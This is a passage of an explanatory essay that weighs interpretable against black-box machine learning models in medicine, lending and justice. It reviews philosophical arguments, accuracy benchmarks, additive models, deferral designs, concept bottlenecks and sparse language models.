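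How a ban would affect private investment is harder to predict. Rudin accepts that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing their models, and expects universities and charities to take an interest. With Wang and Coker, she argues that academics can supply good recidivism models at no cost to the courts. This is plausible for recidivism, where three rules based on public records can predict fairly well, but less so where someone must pay to collect the data or to rebuild the model every two years. A ban would also add the risk that a company spends years on a black box and loses its market when a rival publishes an equally accurate simple model.

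The reporting rule avoids most of these problems because it forbids nothing. A misleading report would do less harm than a wrongly applied ban, and an honest one would often show buyers that they could manage without the black box. But a buyer who does not suffer from the model's mistakes may read the report and buy the black box anyway.

### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

Recent authors mostly argue for making interpretable models the default rather than for banning black boxes. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) proposes that models guiding real clinical decisions should normally be interpretable, or hybrids that ensure interpretability, while black boxes may still be useful in research. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) likewise recommends classical interpretable models as the first choice in high-stakes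 clinical settings. But it advises against them when relationships are highly non-linear or involve complex interactions, because they may then oversimplify and mislead. Some interpretable models can capture part of this complexity. The GA2M, for example, shows non-linear effects as curves and pairwise interactions as heat maps.

*Epistemic Compression* (2026) goes further and argues that complex models are hard to recalibrate when conditions change, whereas people can update a simple model with very little data. This would be a reason to choose the simple model even if a black box did better on today's records. The paper predicts that by 2029, in trials at several hospitals, large black-box models will often fail to beat established simple scores by at least 0.05 AUC on common tasks such as predicting death or sepsis. It also predicts that by 2031 regulators will be moving towards guidance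 that favours interpretable designs for AI that makes high-stakes decisions on its own.

The threshold of 0.05 favors simple models, since a black box that was better by 0.04 would count as a failure. The paper also acknowledges that its evidence comes only from fields where researchers have published tests under changed conditions.

In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) advise developers to prefer interpretable models whenever performance requirements allow. They compare a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but gives no reasons with a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They say most people involved would hesitate to trust the tool, and offer this as a reason to demand interpretability. But choosing the doctor would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

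## The case for putting effectiveness first

Anyone who would choose a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time over a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time already accepts much of the case for effectiveness. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that any preference for a less accurate decision-maker, human or machine, "carries risks to patient health and welfare". Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote him at length in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and name him as the figurehead of one camp in the debate over whether medical AI must be explainable. They reviewed 34 papers on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

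### How much the position claims

None of these writers quite holds the most extreme version of this view, that interpretability is worthless. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) comes closest, arguing that attempts to explain a black box may tell doctors nothing relevant to a decision and can lead to misplaced trust. But it criticizes after-the-fact explanations, not models that people can read directly.

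London holds that interpretability is secondary, at least in fields such as medicine where people understand causes poorly. So do McCoy and colleagues (2022), who call explainability a means to trust and control but "not a critical end in and of itself". *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (Watson, 2021) reports the strictest form of this view, an earlier argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

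A weaker version of the argument is that people should choose interpretable models only when they lose little effectiveness by doing so. This is close to the view of some of London's critics. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build in transparency whenever the loss in performance is tolerable, and decide case by case what is tolerable. They and London therefore disagree less about whether accuracy matters than about how much of it to give up for an interpretable model.

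### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London first argues that medicine already relies on opaque decisions. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades without knowing why it works. McCoy and colleagues add paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery, all of which have mechanisms that are at least partly unclear. Doctors use these treatments because experience and trials have shown that they help. If a black box passes an equally demanding test, rejecting it for being opaque seems inconsistent. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument.

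Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. McCoy and colleagues cite drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors gave to people after heart attacks to prevent deaths. The drugs caused more deaths instead. In both cases, a doctor could have clearly explained to the patient why a harmful treatment was supposed to work.

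These cases show that a good reason can't replace a test, but they don't show that an opaque model is better than a readable one that has passed the same test. They also concern how a treatment works, rather than why it was chosen for a patient. Nobody fully knows what lithium does in the brain, but a doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient led to the decision. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote argues that a doctor can notice that a patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials and decide not to prescribe. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor could also compare the patient with the people in a black box's training data. That works for age and ethnicity, but not for a feature that nobody knows the model is using, such as the type of X-ray machine.

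Another critic discussed in Blackman and Veerapen's review points out that a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary hospitals, whereas a model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. A model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen blame such failures on the data and development, not on opacity. They are right about this example, since an interpretable model would also fail on dark photographs.

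Cinà and colleagues think drugs are the wrong comparison. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because they need to know how it works to control some of its failures. Cinà and colleagues argue that AI needs similar oversight because it can become less reliable when its inputs change, disadvantage particular groups and spread quickly to many patients. They also regard ignorance of how a drug works as a problem to solve rather than a standard for other tools. Blackman and Veerapen prefer a comparison with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh them against everything else they know. But doctors can read a guideline and see which patients its writers had in mind.

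Cinà and colleagues also argue that hospitals can have both a proper trial and a model they understand. Trials are slow and expensive, and most drugs that enter them fail. A developer who sees that a model relies on something medically absurd can drop the model before any patient enrols. They agree with London that only testing can establish that a treatment works, but they think interpretability is still useful.

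### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a doctor may believe a result that nobody can follow. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor is justified in trusting a dose if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek first worked out for computer simulations. It relies on four kinds of evidence:

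- verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how someone built it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- the judgement of experts.

A hospital could check dose-AI without anyone having to follow its calculation. It might compare the system's doses with ones that specialists had worked out, change a patient's recorded weight by a kilogram to see whether the dose jumps, ask other hospitals about their experience, and have oncologists review unusual results.

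Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot do the same job. Suppose a second algorithm explains a skin cancer classifier by listing the size, shape and colour of the mole. The second algorithm is opaque too, so unless someone can vouch for it, the doctor has no reason to believe that the list describes the classifier. This is a good argument against after-the-fact explanations, and Rudin would agree with much of it, but it does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma mainly suggest that building such models might defeat the purpose of having AI. The readable pneumonia model that matched its black-box rivals is evidence that it need not.

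Their theory also depends on someone collecting the evidence. In a footnote they describe COMPAS as "a highly accurate AI system", although it was wrong about a third of the time in Broward County. This error doesn't refute the theory, but it shows how easily a system's reputation can be mistaken for evidence of its reliability. Evidence from one hospital may also not apply to another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

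Their conclusion is more modest than their title suggests. They accept that transparency can add to the evidence that an algorithm is reliable, and they say that reliability justifies believing a result but does not by itself justify acting on it. For example, an algorithm might warn that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Even a reliable algorithm cannot settle which choice is right.

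Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between belief and action. The gap matters in the sepsis case because a doctor who knows that the warning is usually right still doesn't know whether a faulty temperature reading triggered it for this baby, and may need to know that to decide whether to wait.

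### What a less accurate model costs

Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease. A black box detects 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people. A readable model detects 88% and wrongly flags 7%. The readable model misses 20 more patients and flags 1,980 more healthy people, who then need further tests. If each follow-up costs $500, the extra tests cost almost $1 million. London argues that anyone who prefers the readable model owes those patients a benefit of at least equal value.

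Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring a model to be interpretable always risks making it less effective and can never make it more effective. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can equal the best model of any kind but cannot beat it. The logic is sound, but the loss could be zero. The argument also compares the best models that could exist, whereas a hospital has to choose among those that developers have found with limited data. Requiring interpretability can lead developers to a model that does better on new patients, or help them notice errors in the data. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers have other ways to avoid fitting the data too closely, such as testing on cases held back from training. These methods help, but they don't guarantee that developers will find the best black box.

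One critic in the review objects that people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. A more accurate model won't save more patients if doctors disregard it.

London disputes the apparent lesson of the 1990s asthma case, that an accurate model can kill. He argues that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, whereas the researchers wanted to know who would die without it. If the data had included each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. On this view, people should use a model only for the task on which it has been validated. London adds that people may be more likely to misuse a readable model, because seeing a pattern tempts them to treat it as a cause.

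This diagnosis of what went wrong is fair, but it gives less weight to the readable rule that alerted the researchers. Without that rule, they might have discovered the problem through patient deaths in a trial where the network decided who went home.

Some people are owed an explanation as well as an accurate answer. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts London's point that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, but argues that fair procedures demand explainability when a hospital allocates scarce care. A patient who is denied the last intensive care bed has a claim to know why. Explanations also matter when doctors and families disagree about ending treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research consistently finds that a lack of transparency contributes to these disputes, although a more accurate prognosis may partly make up for it. Blackman and Veerapen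 answer that a human who uses a black box as one source among several can still give reasons and hear an appeal, but they are persuaded by the case against black boxes that decide on their own.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Human experts are opaque too. A radiologist who sees a tumour cannot list the weights that her brain gave to each shadow. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues review evidence that much human decision-making lacks transparency, and worry that regulators hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

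1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

Hill rejects the second step, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A court can choose a simpler model, but nobody can reduce a judge's brain to three rules. A lawyer can also question a witness about what he noticed and press him on the answer. One judge's prejudice affects the people who appear in that court, while a fault in a model affects everyone it scores. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

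A model is easier to test than a person, which strengthens the case for putting effectiveness first. An auditor can give a model the same case 10,000 times, changing only the applicant's postcode, which would be impractical with a human judge. The auditor can therefore learn more about how a black box behaves than about how an expert behaves, even if the expert gives fluent reasons.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only supports choosing black boxes over human experts. It gives a hospital no reason to prefer a black box to an equally accurate interpretable model, which is the comparison Rudin cares about.

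### Tasks with no interpretable rival

Some tasks may have no interpretable model that works well. Watson writes that models simple enough to read cannot handle many real problems. In his own field, sequencing can record from a few thousand to a few billion features per sample. Even an expert cannot predict someone's health by looking over a genetic sequence, whereas a small child can sort pictures of animals. Refusing to use a black-box model for a task like this, or for writing text, means having no model at all or returning to an older and perhaps worse method.

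This is the hardest argument for defenders of interpretable models to answer, although people sometimes use it too early, as the organisers of the FICO competition did. Even when no interpretable model performs as well, the black box may not be good for everyone. People of white European ancestry make up about 16% of the world's population but nearly 80% of the subjects in studies that search whole genomes for links to disease. A model trained on such data could produce the best average outcomes among the patients tested and still fail many others. Watson himself says that the choice of model depends on context, and that precision medicine will need ways to make its predictions intelligible.

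### Catching cardiac arrests

Mangalam and Kiyono, who defend readable methods, test their own position with a hypothetical about intensive care. One model predicts 75% of imminent cardiac arrests from five measurements whose relevance doctors understand: heart rate variability, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and lactate, a chemical in the blood. The other predicts 85% by combining hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully follow. A hospital would need a very good reason to turn down the second model, since it would miss 150 of every 1,000 arrests instead of 250.

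But these percentages leave out false alarms, and a model can catch almost any share of cases if it raises enough of them. *OASIS +* (EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) tested nine existing scores on whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. SIRS caught 94% of the deaths, but it also flagged 88% of the survivors, or about 7,500 people. APS-III caught only 16% of the deaths and flagged 2% of the survivors. SIRS looked far more sensitive because of the cut-off for raising an alarm, even though APS-III ranked patients by risk much better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.61.

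Suppose the 1,000 arrests occur among 50,000 patients, and that the opaque model raises false alarms twice as often:

| | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests caught | 750 | 850 |
| False alarm rate (invented) | 5% | 10% |
| False alarms | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 23% | 15% |

Each extra arrest caught now comes with about 25 extra false alarms. If the hospital lowered the readable model's cut-off until the model raised 4,900 false alarms, it might also catch 850 arrests. The opaque model would then have no advantage. If both models had the same false alarm rate, the opaque one would clearly be better on these records.

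A correct alarm helps only if the staff respond in time and can prevent the arrest. If they acted on every correct alarm from the readable model but ignored more than about 12% of those from the opaque one, they would respond to fewer arrests with the opaque model. The figures also describe only one set of patients. Another hospital may not record all the variables, or its doctors may order tests in different circumstances, so the opaque model's 85% could fall below 75% there. The readable model could also do worse, but it has only five inputs, so the staff would have fewer places to look for the cause.

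Mangalam and Kiyono respond to their own example in three ways. First, they argue that such gaps often reflect too little work on the readable model, and cite Caruana's success with pneumonia. This gives reason to doubt that the example is typical, but it does not answer their question, which assumes that developers have already done all they can.

Second, they respond that what matters is how hospitals use the opaque model. Staff should find out which inputs change its output, alter a patient's values to see whether the prediction changes sensibly, study its errors and check its performance on different groups. In effect, they accept the opaque model on conditions, most of which would suit Durán and Jongsma.

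Finally, they argue that urgency is only a limited justification for using black boxes. Physiologists have spent decades identifying useful signals for established clinical problems, so if a black box performs slightly better, the reason may be that nobody has measured those signals properly. Each black box that a hospital accepts in a hurry also weakens the incentive to build a readable alternative.

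They allow opaque models only when the problem is truly intractable for readable methods, developers have systematically tried such methods and failed, users test the opaque model rigorously, and the gain is substantial. They say this describes a small fraction of current practice, but give no count. The second condition could cause harm. If the opaque model's advantage were real and a systematic attempt at a readable one took two years, hospitals that together have 1,000 arrests a year would miss 200 that they could have caught. The hospitals could avoid this by using the opaque model under close testing while developers kept trying to build a readable one.

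## How much accuracy interpretability costs

In Mangalam and Kiyono's hypothetical, the opaque model had a lead of ten cardiac arrests in every hundred. The lead of real black-box models depends mainly on the kind of data. Theory suggests that it should be small when outcomes are noisy and there are few features, and researchers can now check this for tabular data using large comparisons. They have less to compare for images and text, because few people have built interpretable models for them.

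### Many models with almost the same error

Most data sets allow many different models with nearly the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. For a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and a tolerance ε (epsilon), it contains:

```
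all models in the class with error ≤ lowest error in the class + ε
```

In the invented lender's town A, the rule "lend if years in job are above 4.5" makes no mistakes on the six borrowers. With ε at zero, the Rashomon set contains this rule with any cutoff between 3 and 6 years. If the lender tolerates one mistake in six, the cutoff can be anywhere between 2 and 8 years. If it tolerates two, rules about debt also enter the set, and the lender can choose between two quite different reasons for refusing people.

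Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr argued in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They assume that every complicated model in the larger class has a simple one nearby that makes almost the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is wider than the gaps between simple models, it must contain at least one of them.

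Suppose that the risk of default falls steadily from 100% to 0% as a credit rating rises from 0 to 1, and that borrowers are spread evenly along the scale. The best possible model is a straight line, which still has an average squared error of 1/6, or about 0.167, because repayment is partly luck. A table that divides the scale into k equal bands and predicts the average risk in each band adds only 1/(12k²) to that error. With five bands, the table is short enough for a loan officer to memorize, and its total error is 0.170. It therefore belongs to the Rashomon set for any ε above about 0.003.

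Noise in the outcomes narrows the gap in accuracy between models. Suppose one model misjudges 5% of cases and a simpler one 10%, and chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes. The error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. Semenova, Rudin and colleagues described a less direct effect in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023). In noisy data, complicated models fit chance patterns in the training cases and do worse on new ones. A careful analyst responds by moving to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models are good. The Broward County records look like an example, since random forests and seven other methods did about as well on them as three rules.

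The argument that a simple model can be about as accurate as a complicated one weakens as the number of features grows. Dividing each feature into five bands gives 25 cells for two features but nearly ten million for ten, and the small images of handwritten digits that Breiman used had 256 features. Photograph labels also contain little noise, so randomness doesn't erase a complicated model's extra accuracy. Even where an accurate simple model exists, somebody has to find it, which was the hard part with CORELS. And nobody can measure the Rashomon set (the set of models about as accurate as the best one) for a large neural network, so developers rarely know in advance whether it is big enough for the argument to apply.

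### Additive models

An additive model avoids the ten million cells by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, describe it as an extension of linear regression that replaces each constant weight with a smooth function. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula of a generalised additive model is:

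```
log-odds = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)
```

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", b is a constant, and each f is a curve that people can plot. Suppose b is 1.0 in a lender's model, and an applicant's income adds 0.8, her debts subtract 1.5 and her years in the job add 0.2. The total of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance of repayment, and she can see that her debts hurt her most. If each feature is divided into five bands, the curves for ten features take 50 numbers to describe.

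An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, has the same design as the GA2M that matched black boxes at predicting pneumonia deaths. Training begins with flat curves. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. It repeats this for thousands of rounds. It can then add terms such as f12(x1, x2) for a limited number of pairs of features.

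Additive models that sum the effects of single variables and pairs of variables cannot exactly reproduce an interaction among three or more, such as a drug that is dangerous only to patients who are old, have weak kidneys and take a second drug. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where such interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

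A curve is also of little use to people who don't know what its feature means. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of concept in which volunteers rated how well they understood the features of two data sets, one on phone customers who might leave and one on physical signs of smoking. The method took the ten features that best predicted the outcome and kept the five that people understood best. Classification performance stayed high, which suggests that some features are interchangeable, much as models are.

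### Comparisons on ordinary tables

Evidence that interpretable models lose little accuracy goes back decades. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's demonstration that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Even a gap of less than 10% could matter a great deal in medicine.

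Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of modern additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, which avoided the common mistake of tuning one side harder than the other. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This result rules out the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but black boxes could still have a small average lead.

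Doohan and her co-authors collected 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on a total of 430 data sets. On the three most frequently reported measures, including AUC, neither type was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more features, though their advantage narrowed over time. Their advantage on larger data sets fits the theory, since more data lets a complicated model learn real patterns instead of accidental ones. However, the search for papers ended in November 2024, and most of the networks were of a plain, older type trained separately on each data set.

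*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. It includes no black box, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, but it does show that the choice among interpretable models can matter a lot. On the 137 data sets with a numerical target, EBMs came first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Plain linear models came near the bottom. A team that compares a black box only with linear regression may therefore blame interpretability for a loss that an additive model such as an EBM would have avoided. On the 79 yes-or-no data sets, EBMs had a slight edge and naive Bayes did badly, but the rest had no stable order. The properties of a data set did little to predict which method would do best, so a team has to try several.

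In the same study, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree took about 100 times as long as the usual greedy method. Its trees were much smaller and, if anything, slightly less accurate. The delay may not matter, because the greedy method takes a fraction of a second and the search still takes less than a minute. But it adds up for a team that retrains often or tries hundreds of settings.

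### Pretrained models for tables

Most of these comparisons predate tabular foundation models, a new kind of black box that has raised the standard for accuracy. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its makers train once on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. A lender can then use it without training anything. The lender enters data on its past borrowers and new applicants, and the network predicts in one pass whether the applicants will repay. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report by the technology company Xiaomi on its own tabular foundation model, describes a network of about 70 million weights trained entirely on synthetic tables.

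Such a model is opaque in an unusual way, because any rule it applies exists only while it is processing the borrowers' records. The lender in the earlier example saved a rule for each town in a file that a person could open. The network uses the same weights for every town, and those weights contain nothing about either town.

The Xiaomi report includes results for both foundation models and EBMs from TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 data sets. The benchmark rates models by Elo, the chess rating system. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win on about 91% of data sets. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, so the benchmark also reports how far a model's error would have to fall, on average, to match the best model on each data set. The last column below converts that figure into AUC for a hypothetical task on which the best model reaches 0.900.

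| Model | Elo | Average shortfall | AUC on the invented task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM, a foundation model | 1782 | 4.4% | 0.895 |
| TabPFN-3, a foundation model | 1650 | 9.6% | 0.889 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1336 | 16.3% | 0.881 |
| EBM, tuned | 1222 | 19.6% | 0.876 |
| Random forest, tuned | 1136 | 21.8% | 0.872 |
| Linear model, tuned | 931 | 34.4% | 0.848 |

The EBM beats the random forest, which Breiman rated A+ for prediction, and comes close to XGBoost. By their ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM about two times in three, but usually by very little. TabFM should beat the EBM 96% of the time, and the difference in the last column is about 0.02. That is similar to the gap between AUCs of 0.917 and 0.900, which *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes as a real loss. EBMs lag XGBoost by more on the 13 data sets with a numerical target. The best versions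 of both combine several tuned models, and on these data sets their shortfalls are 14.5% for EBMs and 9.0% for XGBoost.

Xiaomi has a stake in its own model's rank, but not in that of EBMs. *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which presents a competing foundation model, gives an October ranking of 37 methods that omits EBMs but has the same broad order, with foundation models at the top, boosted trees in the middle and linear models near the bottom.

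The lead of the best black-box models is recent. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark in June 2025, the best version of XGBoost had an average shortfall of 9.1%. By September 2026 the shortfall had grown to 16.0% because other models had improved. The older finding that interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data was accurate for the black boxes of its time. It still holds reasonably well against boosted trees, but on average it no longer holds against the best models of late 2026.

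The gap on a particular task can differ from these averages. A task with a noisy outcome, such as predicting arrests, may still show no gap. Measuring it is now quick, since TabFM needs no tuning and takes about 39 seconds of preparation per 1,000 rows, and an EBM with its default settings takes about seven. A hospital or court could make the comparison behind Rudin's proposed reporting rule in an afternoon, by running both models on its own records to see how much accuracy it would lose by using the readable one.

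### Passing on the hard cases

A developer can use different models for different cases. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, a study of kidney placement, readable rules settle the clear cases and pass the rest on. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient. Organisations that place kidneys normally offer each one to patients in a fixed order, and some kidneys get so many refusals that they deteriorate before anyone accepts. An organisation can avoid this by skipping some patients on the list, but that is unfair to them.

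The system estimates the probability p that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order has a loss of 1, since the kidney may go to waste, and skipping patients needlessly has a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is then 1 − p for keeping to the order and 0.5p for skipping. These are equal when p is 2/3, so the system should keep to the order when p is above 2/3 and skip patients when it is below.

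Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest, make the estimate. Each estimate has a 99% confidence interval, and a model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. For one group of kidneys with a very poor quality score, scarred filters and damaged blood vessels, the tree's interval runs from 3% to 7%, so it recommends skipping. For another group, with a good score but some scarring between the filters, the interval runs from 49% to 71%, so either action could be right and the tree abstains.

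If the two models agree, or if one recommends an action and the other abstains, the system follows the recommendation. If both abstain or they contradict each other, it passes the kidney on. In practice a person could then decide, but in the study XGBoost did. The results on 21,574 test kidneys were:

| Recommendations | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
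| Both models, same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| None, or contradictory | 6.5% | passed on | 70.4% |

The rules decided 93.5% of cases. Overall accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, but the average decision cost was 9.1% higher. The cost rose proportionally more than the error rate because the extra mistakes were mainly the higher-cost type, which kept hard-to-place kidneys in the normal order.

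About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model made a recommendation. On those, the tree alone did only slightly better than chance, and XGBoost was clearly better. If the system had passed them on too, the extra cost would have fallen to about 3%, and rules would still have settled 79.4% of cases. The extra cost of interpretability here therefore depends a good deal on which cases the designers choose to pass on, and they could have chosen better.

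Doctors can also check the rules against medical evidence, which they cannot do with XGBoost. This matters because the accuracy figures measure agreement with what surgeons and patients accepted in the past, which may not have been wise. The researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the 113 rules behind the recommendations with medical literature. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight recommends skipping patients when a kidney has a good quality score but the donor's blood contained a lot of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys are injured. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well after transplantation. XGBoost learned from the same history and may have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. Doctors have yet to review the agent's proposals, but they could read 113 rules in a day or two.

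Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, put the option to pass a case on into the tree itself. Each end point of the tree either gives an answer or sends the case to a black box. In the simplest version, a standard algorithm grows the tree first, and each end point then hands its cases over if:

```
black box's mistakes + λ × number of cases < tree's mistakes
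```

The penalty λ is added for each case that the tree passes to the black box, because that case loses a readable answer. Suppose that 100 training cases reach an end point of the tree, where the tree misclassifies 20 and the black box eight. With λ at 0.10, passing them on scores 8 + 10 = 18, which is less than the tree's 20, so they go to the black box. With λ at 0.15, the score is 8 + 15 = 23, so the tree classifies them. A developer can adjust λ until the share of readable answers suits the task.

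Schwartz and colleagues averaged results over 15 data sets. Accuracy on new cases was about 85.5% when they required the readable tree to handle at least a quarter of the training cases, and 83.9% when they required it to handle at least three-quarters. Tripling that minimum share therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. More elaborate ways of growing the tree made little difference on most of the data.

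This design has an advantage over a black box explained after the fact. Two people who follow the same path through the tree to an answer always get the same answer, and a person whose case goes to the black box can see why it went there. But that person cannot see why the black box decided as it did. If the hard cases come mostly from one group, such as patients with several illnesses, that group will get most of the unexplained decisions.

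### Concepts for images

A decision tree works poorly on raw pixels, but it can use facts about what a picture shows. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates a list of human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the shape of its beak. A second stage predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the first stage misjudges the beak's shape, an ornithologist can correct that concept and see whether the prediction changes.

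A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from an image, then bases its answer on those concepts alone, so its accuracy suffers when the list omits a useful detail. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design and reported that its versions misidentified roughly 20% to 24% of birds, compared with about 17% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis that radiologists already use, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The loss seems to depend on how completely the concepts describe what matters for the prediction. The design also requires every concept to be labelled in the training images, which is expensive when the labeller must be a radiologist.

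The design is often harder to interpret than it sounds. The first stage is still a black box, and the second, according to Schwartz and colleagues, is often a neural network too. A person can see that the first stage detected a curved beak but not what in the picture led it to do so. The prototype networks from Rudin's group have a similar limitation.

They replaced that second network, which had about 60,000 weights, with one of their trees. The task was to identify which of 200 bird species a picture showed, using 112 concepts. The tree was up to eight questions deep, which gives at most 256 end points, enough for one per species. It matched the accuracy of the original concept model while answering 57% of the pictures itself. An ordinary image network, working directly from the pixels, handled the other 43%. Using a readable second stage for more than half of the pictures therefore did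 not reduce accuracy compared with the concept model, though the black box may have made up for the tree's weaknesses on the rest.

### Language models

Text is the hardest case for interpretable models because nobody has a list of concepts that covers everything a person might write about, and a model that writes well needs far more weights than anyone could read. Researchers have still tried to restrict the form of language models to make them interpretable.

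In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described one attempt to make a language model easier to interpret. In an ordinary language model, almost every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the model that weren't needed for a particular task and studied the small remaining circuit.

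One task was to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects which kind it is. A later step copies the kind from the opening mark to the end of the text. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

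The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio held for larger models, a company that spends $10 million to train an ordinary model would need at least $1 billion to train a sparse equivalent. Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that the model was at most about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The circuits explain simple, isolated tasks, and nobody has used this method to trace how a model writes an essay or answers a medical question.

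Steerling-8B, released in February 2026 by the San Francisco company Guide Labs, is closer to a concept bottleneck. It has eight billion weights and passes much of its internal signal through a layer of concepts, some named by people and others discovered in training. Users can see which concepts contributed to each piece of text and turn some of them up or down. The company says the model has about 90% of the capability of existing models. That figure depends heavily on the choice of tests and rivals, and Steerling-8B is small compared with Grok-1, which had 314 billion weights in 2024. If the figure is roughly right, a concept layer reduces capability far less than sparse weights do. It also reveals less, because the computation that produces the concepts remains opaque.

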